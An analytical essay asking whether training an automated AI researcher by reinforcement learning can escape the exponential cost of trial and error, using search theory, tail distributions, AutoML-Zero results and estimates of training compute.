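# Using reinforcement learning to automate AI research: can it escape the cost of trial and error?

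## The proposal to train an AI researcher by reward, and the objection to it

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work that people now do to improve AI systems. They think of a change to a model's architecture, training method or data, write the code, run the experiment and interpret the result. AI companies already hand much of the coding and monitoring to agents, which are language models that can run programs and act over many steps. Choosing which changes to test has been harder to automate. One proposal is to train a model to do this by reinforcement learning. The model proposes designs, a computer builds and tests them, and the model receives a reward when they turn out better. The objection is that reinforcement learning is itself trial and error, which becomes very expensive when every trial means training an AI system.

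The answer matters for forecasts. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that predictions of explosive AI progress rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better AI systems, which then produce better ones. If rewarded trials can train a capable AI researcher at a bearable cost, that cycle could start within a few years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the cost grows exponentially, the same method might produce a useful assistant but get no further.

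Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced that date on a livestream in autumn 2025. He also announced a nearer goal, which The Information reported as AI that does research at the level of an intern by September 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the nearer goal met by the company's own measurements. OpenAI defined an intern-level system as one that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The 2028 system would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, found that no company has yet disclosed a system that does this.

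The researcher differs from the intern largely in research judgement, the ability to tell which designs are promising before running them. In OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. But according to the news site Infobae (2026), which summarises the same report, the staff who ran the first stage of training for the GPT-6 Astra model credited people with every idea they named as central to it. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. Others at the company said that agents still lack research taste.

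### Policy, episode, reward, update

Lehman (2025) describes reinforcement learning as aiming to maximise rewards in an environment by taking intelligent actions, and compares it to learning a video game by trial and error. The policy is the trained model's rule for choosing what to do next. In a language model, this is the network itself, which uses its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) to assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and the reward is a number that scores the attempt. An update changes the weights slightly to make the choices in well-rewarded episodes more probable and those in badly rewarded episodes less probable.

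A common version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times, earns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its own reward minus that average, so a correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. (The standard formula also divides by the spread of the rewards.) The update makes every word of an attempt more or less likely, depending on the attempt's advantage. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The score also doesn't show which step in a failed attempt went wrong.

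### One training process inside another

When the task is AI research, each episode contains a second training process. The outer loop trains the researcher by drawing proposals from the policy, collecting their rewards and updating the policy's weights. Each reward requires training and then testing a separate AI system built to the proposed design. The researcher receives only that system's score.

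Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built this arrangement in full. Their researcher was Qwen3-30B, an open language model with 30 billion weights. It worked on a model of 124 million weights, trained from scratch to predict web text, and a model of 1.5 billion weights, trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to solve mathematics problems. For the second model, each trial in the researcher's own reinforcement learning was a whole run of reinforcement learning.

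In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Daniel Paleka, a machine-learning researcher, describes the outer loop as reinforcement learning on the "idea->code->experiment->result process". He thinks the proper way to teach an AI which ideas are good would be through conceptual advances in machine learning, but he expects the laboratories to use rewarded trials instead. The web-text task of Si and colleagues illustrates each of these stages.

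The episode begins with a prompt that contains the existing training program and a request to improve it. The researcher model reasons and then writes an idea in ordinary language, such as averaging the weights of several saved copies of the network before testing it. A second language model, which the outer loop leaves unchanged, turns the idea into edits to the program. It writes ten versions in parallel, tries up to twice to repair any version that does not fit the original code, and submits the first one that fits. A scheduler then finds eight free GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, and the small model trains on them for 25 minutes.

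The result is the validation loss, a measure of how badly the small model predicts text it has not seen. The reward is one divided by that loss, or zero if the idea's code crashes. The unmodified program reaches a loss of 3.255, which would give a reward of about 0.307. An idea that lowered the loss to 3.20 would get about 0.313. Most of the reward therefore comes from proposing something that runs, and very little from improving on the existing design.

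The outer loop has to wait for the scores from a whole batch of ideas before it can compare them, adjust the researcher's weights and send the same prompt again. Si and colleagues drew 128 ideas at a time for the web-text task, using 1,024 GPUs in parallel, and 256 ideas at a time for the mathematics task, using 256 GPUs. By contrast, in the more usual applications of reinforcement learning to language models, a program checks a mathematical answer almost instantly.

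Paleka's own worry is about this last stage. Finding out which ideas are good, he writes, "requires sparse empirical outcomes that happen long after the idea is formulated". The reward is a single number at the end of a long chain of decisions, and even a very capable policy can't get it before the experiment has finished. He concludes that AI can speed up research sooner through the parts of the work with clear and plentiful rewards, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments and catching bugs, while people and AI do the research together.

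The prompt in that experiment never changed, so the researcher model could not take earlier results into account when it wrote a new idea. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, define the task in a way that is closer to what a human researcher does. At each step the policy sees a research state *s*, made up of the task and a record of the designs already tried with their outcomes. It proposes a new design *a*. The gain is

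*g*(*s*, *a*) = *b* − *ℓ*,

where *b* is the validation loss of a reference design and *ℓ* the loss of the new one. Training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the expected gain over many such states, and the test uses tasks that were absent from training. A policy that does well on this measure has learned something about what to try next in general, beyond the answer to one particular problem.

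### What the proposal is not

Two simpler procedures also build and test designs, and are easy to mistake for training a researcher. The simplest is untrained search, in which a fixed rule generates candidate designs, a computer tests them, and the best one is kept. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* includes brute-force search through the space of possible algorithms, perhaps near the current one, as one way its imagined AI improves. Such a rule uses no knowledge of machine learning. After a thousand failures, the search may have a better design to start from, but the rule still generates candidates in the same way.

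A language model with fixed weights can search too, and its guesses are far better informed because it was trained on much of the published research. One example is AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, which stores past attempts and uses them to write new prompts (*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, 2026). Si and colleagues ran a similar search alongside their reinforcement learning. After a first batch of new ideas, they asked the model in each later round both to combine ideas that had beaten the baseline and to invent ideas unlike those already tried, shifting towards combination as the search went on. The model's proposals improve during such a search only because the prompt holds more results. Its weights don't change, so it must work out the same design knowledge again for each new task, a limitation that *HarnessTTT* (2026) attributes to all methods of this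 kind.

Reinforcement learning stores the results in the model's weights, so they persist after the prompt is gone. How widely the model can apply what it learned depends on the training. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* trains a policy on a single problem, with the sole aim of solving that problem. Lin and colleagues train on 40 tasks and test on 10 others. An automated AI researcher would need the broader kind of training, since a laboratory wants help with problems that nobody has posed yet.

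### The objection in four premises

No single text seems to contain the whole objection. The following reconstruction draws on several writers, most of whom assert only part of it.

1. Whatever such a system learns beyond its starting model, it learns from scored trials.
2. A trial in AI research means building and testing an AI system, which is expensive.
3. The number of trials grows exponentially with the improvement required.
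4. Training the searcher by reward moves this cost into the outer loop and does not remove it.

If all four hold, reinforcement learning cannot escape the cost of trial and error, and an AI researcher trained this way will run out of money or computers before it gets far. This conclusion is narrower than general scepticism about AI in research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the sceptical arguments, stresses that none of them limits what AI can achieve when its self-improvement is bounded and people direct the work.

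Premise 1 follows from how the update works, because the reward is the only new information that enters the weights. The premise does not cover what the starting model had already learned from text. The survey also reports that models get worse when they train on their own output without any outside signal, which is a reason to think the trials must be real. On this view, a model cannot improve its research judgement by reasoning alone and needs evidence from the world about which of its ideas worked.

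Lin and colleagues support the second premise with a worked example. Training one model of 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens (word fragments) takes about 45 hours on a single B200, a recent Nvidia GPU. An ordinary course of reinforcement learning might have 100 updates, each drawing 8 proposals for each of 32 research states, which makes 25,600 trials. Running them all would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million, even though the model is far smaller than any that a leading laboratory sells. Rohan Pandey, who works on automated laboratories for materials science, argues in *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* that research is compute-bound and that a few agents running training experiments will soon use up the available GPUs. Trials also take time. *State of play of AI progress* dismisses as very unlikely a forecast that AI could speed up AI progress a hundredfold within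 a few years, training time included.

Premise 3 is the boldest of the four, and the closest published argument concerns computation rather than trials. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, reports the bearish view that each additional "nine" of reliability takes ten times the resources, so that going from 90% to 99% takes a tenfold increase and reaching 99.9% takes another. He also reports the bullish reply that there are still plenty of improvements to algorithms that require few resources. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the milder assumption that new ideas become harder to find as research advances, and concludes that an intelligence explosion requires AI to improve itself faster than the difficulty rises. Neither work shows that the number of designs a researcher must test grows exponentially, which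 the objection requires.

If the number of trials does grow exponentially, each equal step of improvement multiplies it by some factor *r*. Achieving *k* steps then takes *N* = *N*₀ × *r*ᵏ trials, where *N*₀ is a constant, and the total cost is *N* times *c*, the cost of one trial. With *r* = 10, a laboratory that makes its trials ten times cheaper can afford only one more step on the same budget, and it needs another tenfold saving for the step after that. Cheaper trials therefore only postpone the point at which further improvement becomes unaffordable, unless the savings keep compounding too.

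Premise 4 is the objector's answer to the obvious reply that a trained researcher needs fewer trials because it knows where to look. Suppose it finds a design in ten trials that a blind search would have needed ten thousand to find. By premise 1, it learned where to look from scored trials, so the objector counts those trials too. Lin and colleagues similarly complain that earlier methods depend on real experiments for their training signal, which limits learning at scale.

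The trial and error in the outer loop is less of a burden when it can be amortised over many later problems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* trains a policy on a single problem, so the training is itself the search and no later problems benefit from it. A policy that generalised to new models and new kinds of design could spread the same trial and error over every later search.

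## How many designs must be tried

The third premise of the objection is that the number of trials grows exponentially with the improvement required. Whether it does depends on how rare good designs are and on how much a failed trial reveals about where they lie. The simplest case assumes that failures reveal nothing. If every trial succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before, the average number of trials up to the first success is

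*N* = 1/*p*.

If each proposal has a probability *p* of success, the first success takes 1/*p* trials on average, so a design that turns up once in a thousand proposals takes a thousand trials. The actual number varies a lot. After 1/*p* trials, there is still about a 37% chance that the search has found nothing, and a laboratory that wants to be 95% sure of a success must plan for about 3/*p*. To reduce the number of trials, the laboratory has to raise *p* or break one very unlikely success into a series of likelier ones.

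### When only the full combination works

Suppose a design consists of six choices, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the mix of data, with ten options each, and exactly one combination works. There are 10⁶ combinations, so random guessing takes a million trials on average. Never repeating a failed combination only halves that. Now suppose that testing the same designs shows separately whether each choice is right. Settling one choice then takes at most ten trials, and settling all six takes at most 60. Adding a seventh choice would raise the average for random guessing to ten million trials, but the maximum with separate feedback would rise only to 70.

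Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* uses the example of a safe to show how feedback on each part of a solution reduces the number of attempts needed. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who can only test complete combinations faces 10²⁰ of them and needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, with an average of about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all.

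Design choices in AI often interact, so real problems lie somewhere in between. The best learning rate, for example, depends on the batch size. If the six choices form three pairs, and the score rises only when both choices in a pair are right, each pair takes up to 100 trials and the whole design up to 300. Two groups of three take up to 2,000. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of choices that must be right at once, but only in proportion to the number of groups. So although AI systems have many parts, the premise holds only if better designs require more and more of those parts to be right together.

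The combination lock is a standard worst case in reinforcement learning theory. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the learner moves along a chain of *H* states and picks one of two actions at each. The right action leads to the next state, and the wrong one ends the episode. The learner gets a reward only if it picks the right action all *H* times, and a mistake at the last step earns zero, just like a mistake at the first. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴴ, so a lock with 20 steps takes about a million episodes and a lock with 40 steps about a trillion.

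A learner that can see which state it has reached doesn't need that many episodes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that methods which explore deliberately need a number of episodes only polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. In this lock, the learner can walk to the furthest state it knows how to reach and try an action there. If the episode ends, the other action must be right. The learner makes at most one mistake per state, so it opens the 20-step lock within 21 episodes.

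If the states are hidden, no such method exists. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) proves this for a lock that gives the same signal at every step until the last. With *A* possible actions at each of *m* steps, any learner needs on the order of *A*ᵐ⁻¹ samples, because it learns nothing from the earlier steps.

Practice on shorter locks also helps. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on finding the shapes of molecules, considers a series of locks, each one step longer than the last. A learner that has solved one lock has only one new action to find in the next. Random exploration then takes on the order of *A* × *T*³ samples to solve a lock of *T* steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with on the order of 2ᵀ when starting directly on the longest lock. An AI researcher could similarly work up to a hard design problem through easier versions of it, if such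 versions exist.

The number of trials needed also depends on what the learner keeps track of. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) trained two small neural networks on a ten-step lock in which a wrong action sends the learner back to the start. The network that received its current state as input learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while the one that received only a list of its past actions still could not reach the end after 800,000. There are only ten states to learn about but a great many possible action histories, and a history doesn't show when the learner has gone back to the start.

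AI research resembles the visible lock when a half-finished improvement already lowers the loss a little, and the hidden lock when a design shows no benefit until all its parts are in place. Researchers can add many changes to a training program one at a time and measure each, which suggests that much of the research resembles the visible lock. Developing a wholly new type of architecture may be closer to the hidden lock.

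The 1/*p* rule also appears in the theory of training language models by reward. Yuan and Xie summarise a result that Foster and colleagues proved in 2025 for the common form of training that penalises a model for straying from its starting point. No algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with fewer samples than, roughly, the smaller of two quantities. The first is the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best policy makes an answer more probable than the starting model did. The second, which represents brute-force exploration, is exp(*R*/*β*), where *R* is the highest possible reward and *β* the strength of the penalty. If the starting model proposes the winning design once in a million attempts and the best policy proposes it almost every time, the coverage coefficient is about a million, which is 1/*p* again. The result covers the worst case, and it counts samples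 from the model, which need not all become full trials. Still, reward training has no general way around a very small *p*, so much depends on the judgement that the starting model has already learned.

### Quality as a random draw

Most designs are better or worse than others, whereas an attempt to open a lock either works or fails. Another way to model the search is therefore to treat the quality of each new design as a random draw from a fixed distribution and keep the best design. The number of trials needed then depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how quickly designs become rarer as quality rises.

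In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about one draw in 44 is more than two standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) above the average. About one in 740 is more than three above, one in 32,000 more than four, and one in 3.5 million more than five. The average number of draws needed grows faster than exponentially, because each further standard deviation multiplies it by a larger factor, first 17, then 43, then 110.

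An exponential tail falls off more slowly. The probability that a design exceeds quality *z* is e^(−*θz*), where *θ* is a constant, so each further unit of quality multiplies the number of trials needed by the same factor, which is the assumption behind the objection. Under a power law (Pareto distribution), the probability is *z*^(−*β*), so the number of trials needed grows polynomially, as *z*^*β*. With *β* = 3, a design that is twice as good takes eight times as many trials.

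| Quality required | Trials, normal distribution | Trials, exponential tail (each unit ten times rarer) | Trials, power law (*β* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 100 | 8 |
| 3 | 740 | 1,000 | 27 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 10,000 | 64 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 100,000 | 125 |
| 10 | about 10²³ | 10 billion | 1,000 |

The units differ from column to column, so only the growth down each column is meaningful.

Economists have used this model to explain technological progress. In Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), researchers sample new production techniques from probability distributions, and the best techniques found so far form the technological frontier. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) builds on Kortum's paper and proves that after *K* independent draws from a continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about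 1/*K*, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Records therefore become rare at the same rate in every such search. A thousand trials produce about seven records on average, counting the first trial, and a million produce only about 14. The tail determines how much each record improves on the last. On average, each new best design beats the previous one by the same proportion under a power law, by the same amount with an exponential tail, and by less and less with a normal distribution. Jones calculates that the best of *K* draws grows as *K*^(1/*β*) for the power law, as log *K* for the exponential tail and as the square root of log *K* for the normal distribution. It grows even more slowly, as the logarithm of log *K*, under the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans.

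Nobody seems to have measured what kind of tail the distribution of AI design quality has. niplav, who wrote *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, later disowned much of that model, partly because it made most designs too similar in quality. niplav thinks nearly all possible learning systems are garbage and a few are great, and suggests that what IQ measures is probably lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the quality of AI designs were lognormal with a standard deviation of one in the natural logarithm, finding a design ten times as good as the median would take about 94 trials, and finding one a hundred times as good would take nearly half a million. The number of trials grows faster than any polynomial in the quality sought, but more slowly than an exponential.

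The evidence from economics is indirect, and the two economists read it differently. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* starts from the observation that the number of patents stayed constant while research effort rose exponentially and productivity kept growing, which fits a power law. Jones is uncomfortable having to assume a power law. He points out that it predicts a constant flow of large, valuable new ideas, whereas thin tails require an ever-growing flow of small ones. He takes the substantial rise in patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications as support for thin tails. These figures describe whole economies over decades and may be weak evidence about changes to a training program.

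Jones explains how progress can continue when tails are thin by treating ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. *N* ingredients make 2ᴺ possible recipes, so 20 ingredients make about a million, and each further ingredient doubles the number. With an exponential tail, the best of 2ᴺ recipes improves in proportion to *N*, fast enough for steady growth. But Jones also assumes that researchers who evaluate an ingredient learn the value of every new recipe it makes possible, at a cost that doesn't double with each added ingredient. An objector would dispute this assumption, because if someone has to build and test each recipe separately, the cost becomes exponential again. Many recipes will also be hopeless. Jones recalls that the economist George Akerlof, hearing an early version of the argument, asked whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream.

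Whether the number of trials grows exponentially also depends on how one measures improvement. Suppose that quality means the factor by which a design reduces the computation needed for a given result, and that it follows a power law with *β* = 3. Each doubling of quality then takes eight times as many trials as the one before. The number of trials is polynomial in quality but exponential in the number of doublings, with *r* = 8 in the formula *N* = *N*₀ × *r*ᵏ. Even the power law, the most favorable of the three tails in the table, thus satisfies premise 3 if a "step" of improvement means a doubling. Whether a laboratory can sustain the growing search depends on how much it gains from each doubling, and therefore on growth over successive generations of AI systems.

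### Building on each success

All these calculations assume that every design is a fresh draw from the same distribution. But researchers normally take the best design they have, change something, and keep the change if it helps.

Suppose that a change to the current design raises or lowers its quality by a normally distributed amount with an average of zero. About one change in 6.3 then improves the design by at least one standard deviation. If the researcher adopts each such improvement before looking for the next, ten of them take about 63 trials. Finding a single change to the original design that improves it by ten standard deviations would take about 10²³ trials. The step-by-step route actually needs a little fewer than 63, because the improvements it adopts average about one and a half standard deviations each. The main reply to premise 3 is that the number of trials is proportional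 to the number of steps when each success becomes the new starting point.

Simon also has a parable for this, in *The Architecture of Complexity*. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, assemble watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by telephone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the subassembly he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time a part is added, Tempus completes about one in 23,000 of the watches he starts. Hora needs 111 subassemblies per watch, but he completes about nine in ten of those he starts.

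The calculation of 63 trials assumes that the test can detect a gain of one standard deviation, which a noisy test may not. It also assumes that the new design leaves as much room for improvement as the old one. Poor odds alone increase the number of trials, but it still grows linearly with the total gain, not exponentially. If changes usually do harm, so that the average change lands one standard deviation below the current design, a gain of one standard deviation takes 44 trials and ten such gains take 440, seven times as many as before.

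The problem is more serious if improvements become harder to find. Suppose that the chance of finding the next improvement halves after each success. The first improvement takes 6.3 trials, the second takes 12.6, and so on. Ten improvements then take about 6,400 trials, and 20 take about 6.6 million. The number of trials again grows exponentially, with a base of two. The dispute over premise 3 therefore depends largely on whether the chance of finding the next improvement holds steady or keeps shrinking by some factor as designs get better.

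Cumulative search can also stop at a dead end, a design that no small change improves although a much better one exists elsewhere. In one run of *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, the quality of the simulated AI's algorithm rose from 11 to 79, then 173, then 246, and stayed there for the rest of the published steps. All further growth came from the extra computing power that the model assumes. niplav generated the model's search landscapes with a method for drawing mountain ranges, which produces relatively few abrupt peaks, so they were gentler than many search problems. To escape a dead end, a searcher has to change several things at once, which again makes the number of designs to try rise exponentially with the number of simultaneous changes.

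Interactions between choices can also undo earlier gains. A learning rate that suited the old architecture may be wrong for the new one, so the researcher has to tune it again. Two changes that each gain one standard deviation alone may together gain much less than two. These losses are tolerable if each choice affects only a few others, but if each affects all the others, the researcher effectively has to find the right combination of all of them at once.

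### How rare good algorithms were in AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured how rare good designs are and how much it helps to build on successful ones. The Google team searched for complete machine-learning algorithms in a space of short programs. The programs could use 65 high-school-level mathematical operations, but no concepts from machine learning. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples.

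The easiest task was linear regression, which means learning to predict a number as a weighted sum of other numbers. In a random search, one in every 10⁷ programs beat a hand-designed one, even though the team had simplified the problem by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and by fixing the programs' length to match. The team reports that good algorithms for other trivial tasks can be as rare as one in 10¹².

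The experiments compared random search with evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs. At each step, evolutionary search picks a few programs at random, copies the best of them with a small random change, and discards the oldest in the population. On linear regression, evolution was five times as efficient as random search. Across four versions of the regression task, its relative advantage grew as acceptable programs became rarer. When the data came from a small neural network instead of a linear formula, random search found no solution, but evolution rediscovered the network. When evolution had to handle many such tasks at once, it also rediscovered backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how to adjust a network's weights.

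In a harder experiment, Real and colleagues started from empty programs and used small images. The evolved algorithm beat a two-layer neural network in 13 of 20 runs, and the best one reached 84.1% accuracy on the original images, compared with the network's 82.2%. They attribute evolution's success to intermediate discoveries that were useful by themselves and that later programs could build on.

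Such searches were practical only because each trial took very little computation. One processor core could test between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second, so 10⁷ trials took at most an hour and a half. Lin and colleagues give a figure of 45 GPU-hours for training one modest language model. At that rate, 10⁷ trials would take 450 million GPU-hours.

The rarity figures also apply only to that space of programs. Real and colleagues note that earlier projects had searched among building blocks designed by experts, where good designs were so common that random search did nearly as well as more advanced methods. The AutoML-Zero programs had no loops or function calls, so the search could produce a network with many layers only by discovering each layer separately. If the programs could have repeated a layer, one discovery would have been enough. A language model that proposes changes to working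 code in 2026 starts with far more than high-school arithmetic, so its *p* is much higher, but *p* may fall once the search moves beyond what people have already published.

### Is finding the best AI program exponentially hard?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, offers a more principled argument for premise 3 in *Computation complexity of AGI design*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can handle roughly the full range of problems that people can.) Suppose some measure assigns every program a degree of intelligence. Designing an AGI is then the optimisation problem of finding a program that scores as high as possible. Kosoy conjectures that the time this takes is exponential in the length of the program. There are 2ⁿ programs of *n* bits, so if no method is faster than exhaustive search, each extra bit doubles the work.

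She argues from similarities between AGI and NP-complete problems but doesn't claim a proof. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. A fast method for one of these problems would solve all the others quickly too, and she suspects that mathematics rules out such "magic wands". An AGI would also be a magic wand, because people could give it any problem. She also cites Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning that considers every program that could explain the data. Limiting each program to *T* steps makes the method computable, but running it then takes on the order of *T* × 2ᵀ steps.

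Evolution is the obvious counterexample, since it produced human intelligence by trial and error. Kosoy answers that this may have been extraordinary luck. In an infinite universe, intelligence would evolve somewhere even if it were very improbable, and only those places would contain anyone to wonder about it. On this view, evolution's success is no evidence that engineers could create intelligence from scratch, and they might do better to copy the brain.

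One commenter under the post points out that exponential growth describes what happens as a problem gets larger, so a particular case may still be easy. Kosoy agrees that AGI design could be exponentially hard in general while human-level AGI is still within reach of practical resources. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the broader claim that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, since its results mainly concern methods that must handle every possible case. Another commenter argues that many AI algorithms do well in the average case on problems that are intractable in the worst case. Kosoy replies that there is a theory of average-case hardness too. But that theory needs an account of which problems are typical, and no one has supplied one for AI design.

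Other commenters argue that exhaustive search is the best method only if a bad solution gives no hint of where a good one might be, as with a combination lock, and that real problems usually give many hints. One commenter points out that simple rules of thumb already find good, though not perfect, answers to NP-complete problems, such as planning the shortest tour of several hundred cities. Researchers also don't need the best program of a given length when a good one will do. Kosoy's defenders respond that for some problems even a good approximation is provably hard to find, unless a widely believed conjecture of computer science is false. Kosoy herself suspects that the brain's rules of thumb are so particular that nobody could invent them without copying the brain.

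The success of neural network training seems to support the replies, but it does not settle how hard it is to design what gets trained. A model with 30 billion weights is in effect an enormously long program, and searching all programs of that length would be infeasible. Training still finds a good one because it calculates, for each weight separately, which direction of change would reduce the error. This feedback is available only after someone has fixed the architecture, the data and the training method. For many of those choices, an AI researcher gets only a single score per trial.

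*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) is at the opposite extreme from Kosoy. In its simulation, the number of steps needed to reach the best program grows only with the logarithm of the size of the search space. Each program is a rule for generating other programs, with a fixed probability for each. The current program generates a new one, which replaces it if it has a better score. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program.

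A small example from the paper shows why this is efficient. One program picks at random among four programs, including itself, and would need four steps on average to generate the best one directly. Another of the four generates the best one 75% of the time, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. If the first program can hand over to the second whenever it generates it, the first program's average falls from four steps to 8/3. A program can therefore be a useful stepping stone without being a solution itself, provided that the score reflects its value.

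Wang ran larger versions with up to 2²⁰ programs, about a million. Each doubling of the number of programs added a roughly constant number of expected steps, and all 100 test runs on the largest set reached the best program. However, the simulation computes the score by working backwards from the best program, so it must already know which program that is. Wang acknowledges that this takes longer than going through every program. The result shows how powerful a perfect guide would be, but leaves open how to get one. Wang suggests scoring programs by how well they do on design tasks that someone can check. The outer loop does something close to this when it trains an AI researcher, though the resulting guide would be, in Wang's words, "biased, noisy or inconsistent".

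### Three grades of escape

Even with a method that needs fewer trials, the number of trials may still grow exponentially. In the formula *N* = *N*₀ × *r*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of equal steps of improvement, a method can help in three ways.

- **A smaller constant.** The method reduces *N*₀, which divides the number of trials by the same amount at every level of difficulty.
- **A smaller base.** The method reduces *r*, so each further step multiplies the cost by less. The saving grows with *k*, but the cost remains exponential.
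- **Growth that is no longer exponential.** The number of trials grows in proportion to *k*, or as some power of it, as it does when every success leads on to the next at constant odds.

The table compares an example of each grade with an untrained search in which each step takes ten times as many trials as the one before.

| | Trials for *k* steps | Steps from a million trials | Steps from a billion trials |
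|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained search | 10ᵏ | 6 | 9 |
| Smaller constant (a thousandth of the trials) | 10ᵏ / 1,000 | 9 | 12 |
| Smaller base | 2ᵏ | 19 | 29 |
| No longer exponential | 6.3 × *k* | about 159,000 | about 159 million |

A speed-up measured on one task cannot show which of the three grades a method has reached, because even a thousandfold speed-up is consistent with all of them. An experiment has to compare the method with untrained search at several levels of difficulty, as Real and colleagues did with their regression tasks, and check whether the speed-up grows as the target rises. If it does, the method has done more than divide the number of trials by a constant. It takes measurements over many successive steps in difficulty to tell whether that number still grows exponentially, but with a smaller base, or no longer grows exponentially.

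## What it costs to test one design

One trial can cost millions of times as much as another, so the number of trials alone does not determine what a laboratory spends. The total is *N* × *c*, where *N* is the number of trials and *c* is the cost of each. Laboratories usually lower *c* by testing a smaller or shorter version of the design. This can raise *N*, because such tests are a less reliable guide to the full version and the laboratory may have to try many more candidates to find a good one.

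### Six operations per parameter per token

A rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a language model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. The rule leaves out some operations that matter mainly for very long texts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, *P* counts only the parameters in use.

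Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training one with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴, or five million times as many. Because the estimate multiplies parameters by tokens, shrinking both by a factor of ten cuts the operations needed for a trial by a factor of a hundred.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) convert operations into dollars by dividing by the number of operations a GPU performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly price. The GPU in their calculation could in theory perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. They assume that ordinary training achieves 15% to 35% of that, and that a GPU-hour costs between $1.50 and $3. At 25% and $2 an hour, the small model takes about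 1.3 GPU-hours and costs less than $3. The large one takes 6.7 million GPU-hours and costs about $13.5 million. With 10,000 GPUs, training it still takes four weeks, so testing ten improvements that each build on the last would take most of a year, even if every one worked at the first attempt.

Premise 2 of the objection, that trials are expensive, is therefore true only for large models. Each trial by Si and colleagues took about 3.3 GPU-hours. If results follow a bell curve, finding a design three standard deviations above the average takes about 740 trials, which cost about $2,000 with the small model and $10 billion with the large one.

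### How much of a laboratory's computation goes to experiments

AI companies do most of their spending before the run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of these final runs with total spending on computing for research and development at three companies.

| Company | Period | R&D computation | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
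| MiniMax | late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77% to 90% is an upper limit on the share that goes to trials, because it includes spending on generating training data, basic research and models that the company never releases. Epoch AI's final-run figure for OpenAI counts only the run behind each released version, not the "derisking runs" that prepare for it. MiniMax's figure is uncertain, since about 40% of its final-run spending is a guess about a single video model. Without that model's family, MiniMax's final-run share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do, while engineers debug a failed job or wait for the next one, so their share of operations is probably smaller than their share of spending.

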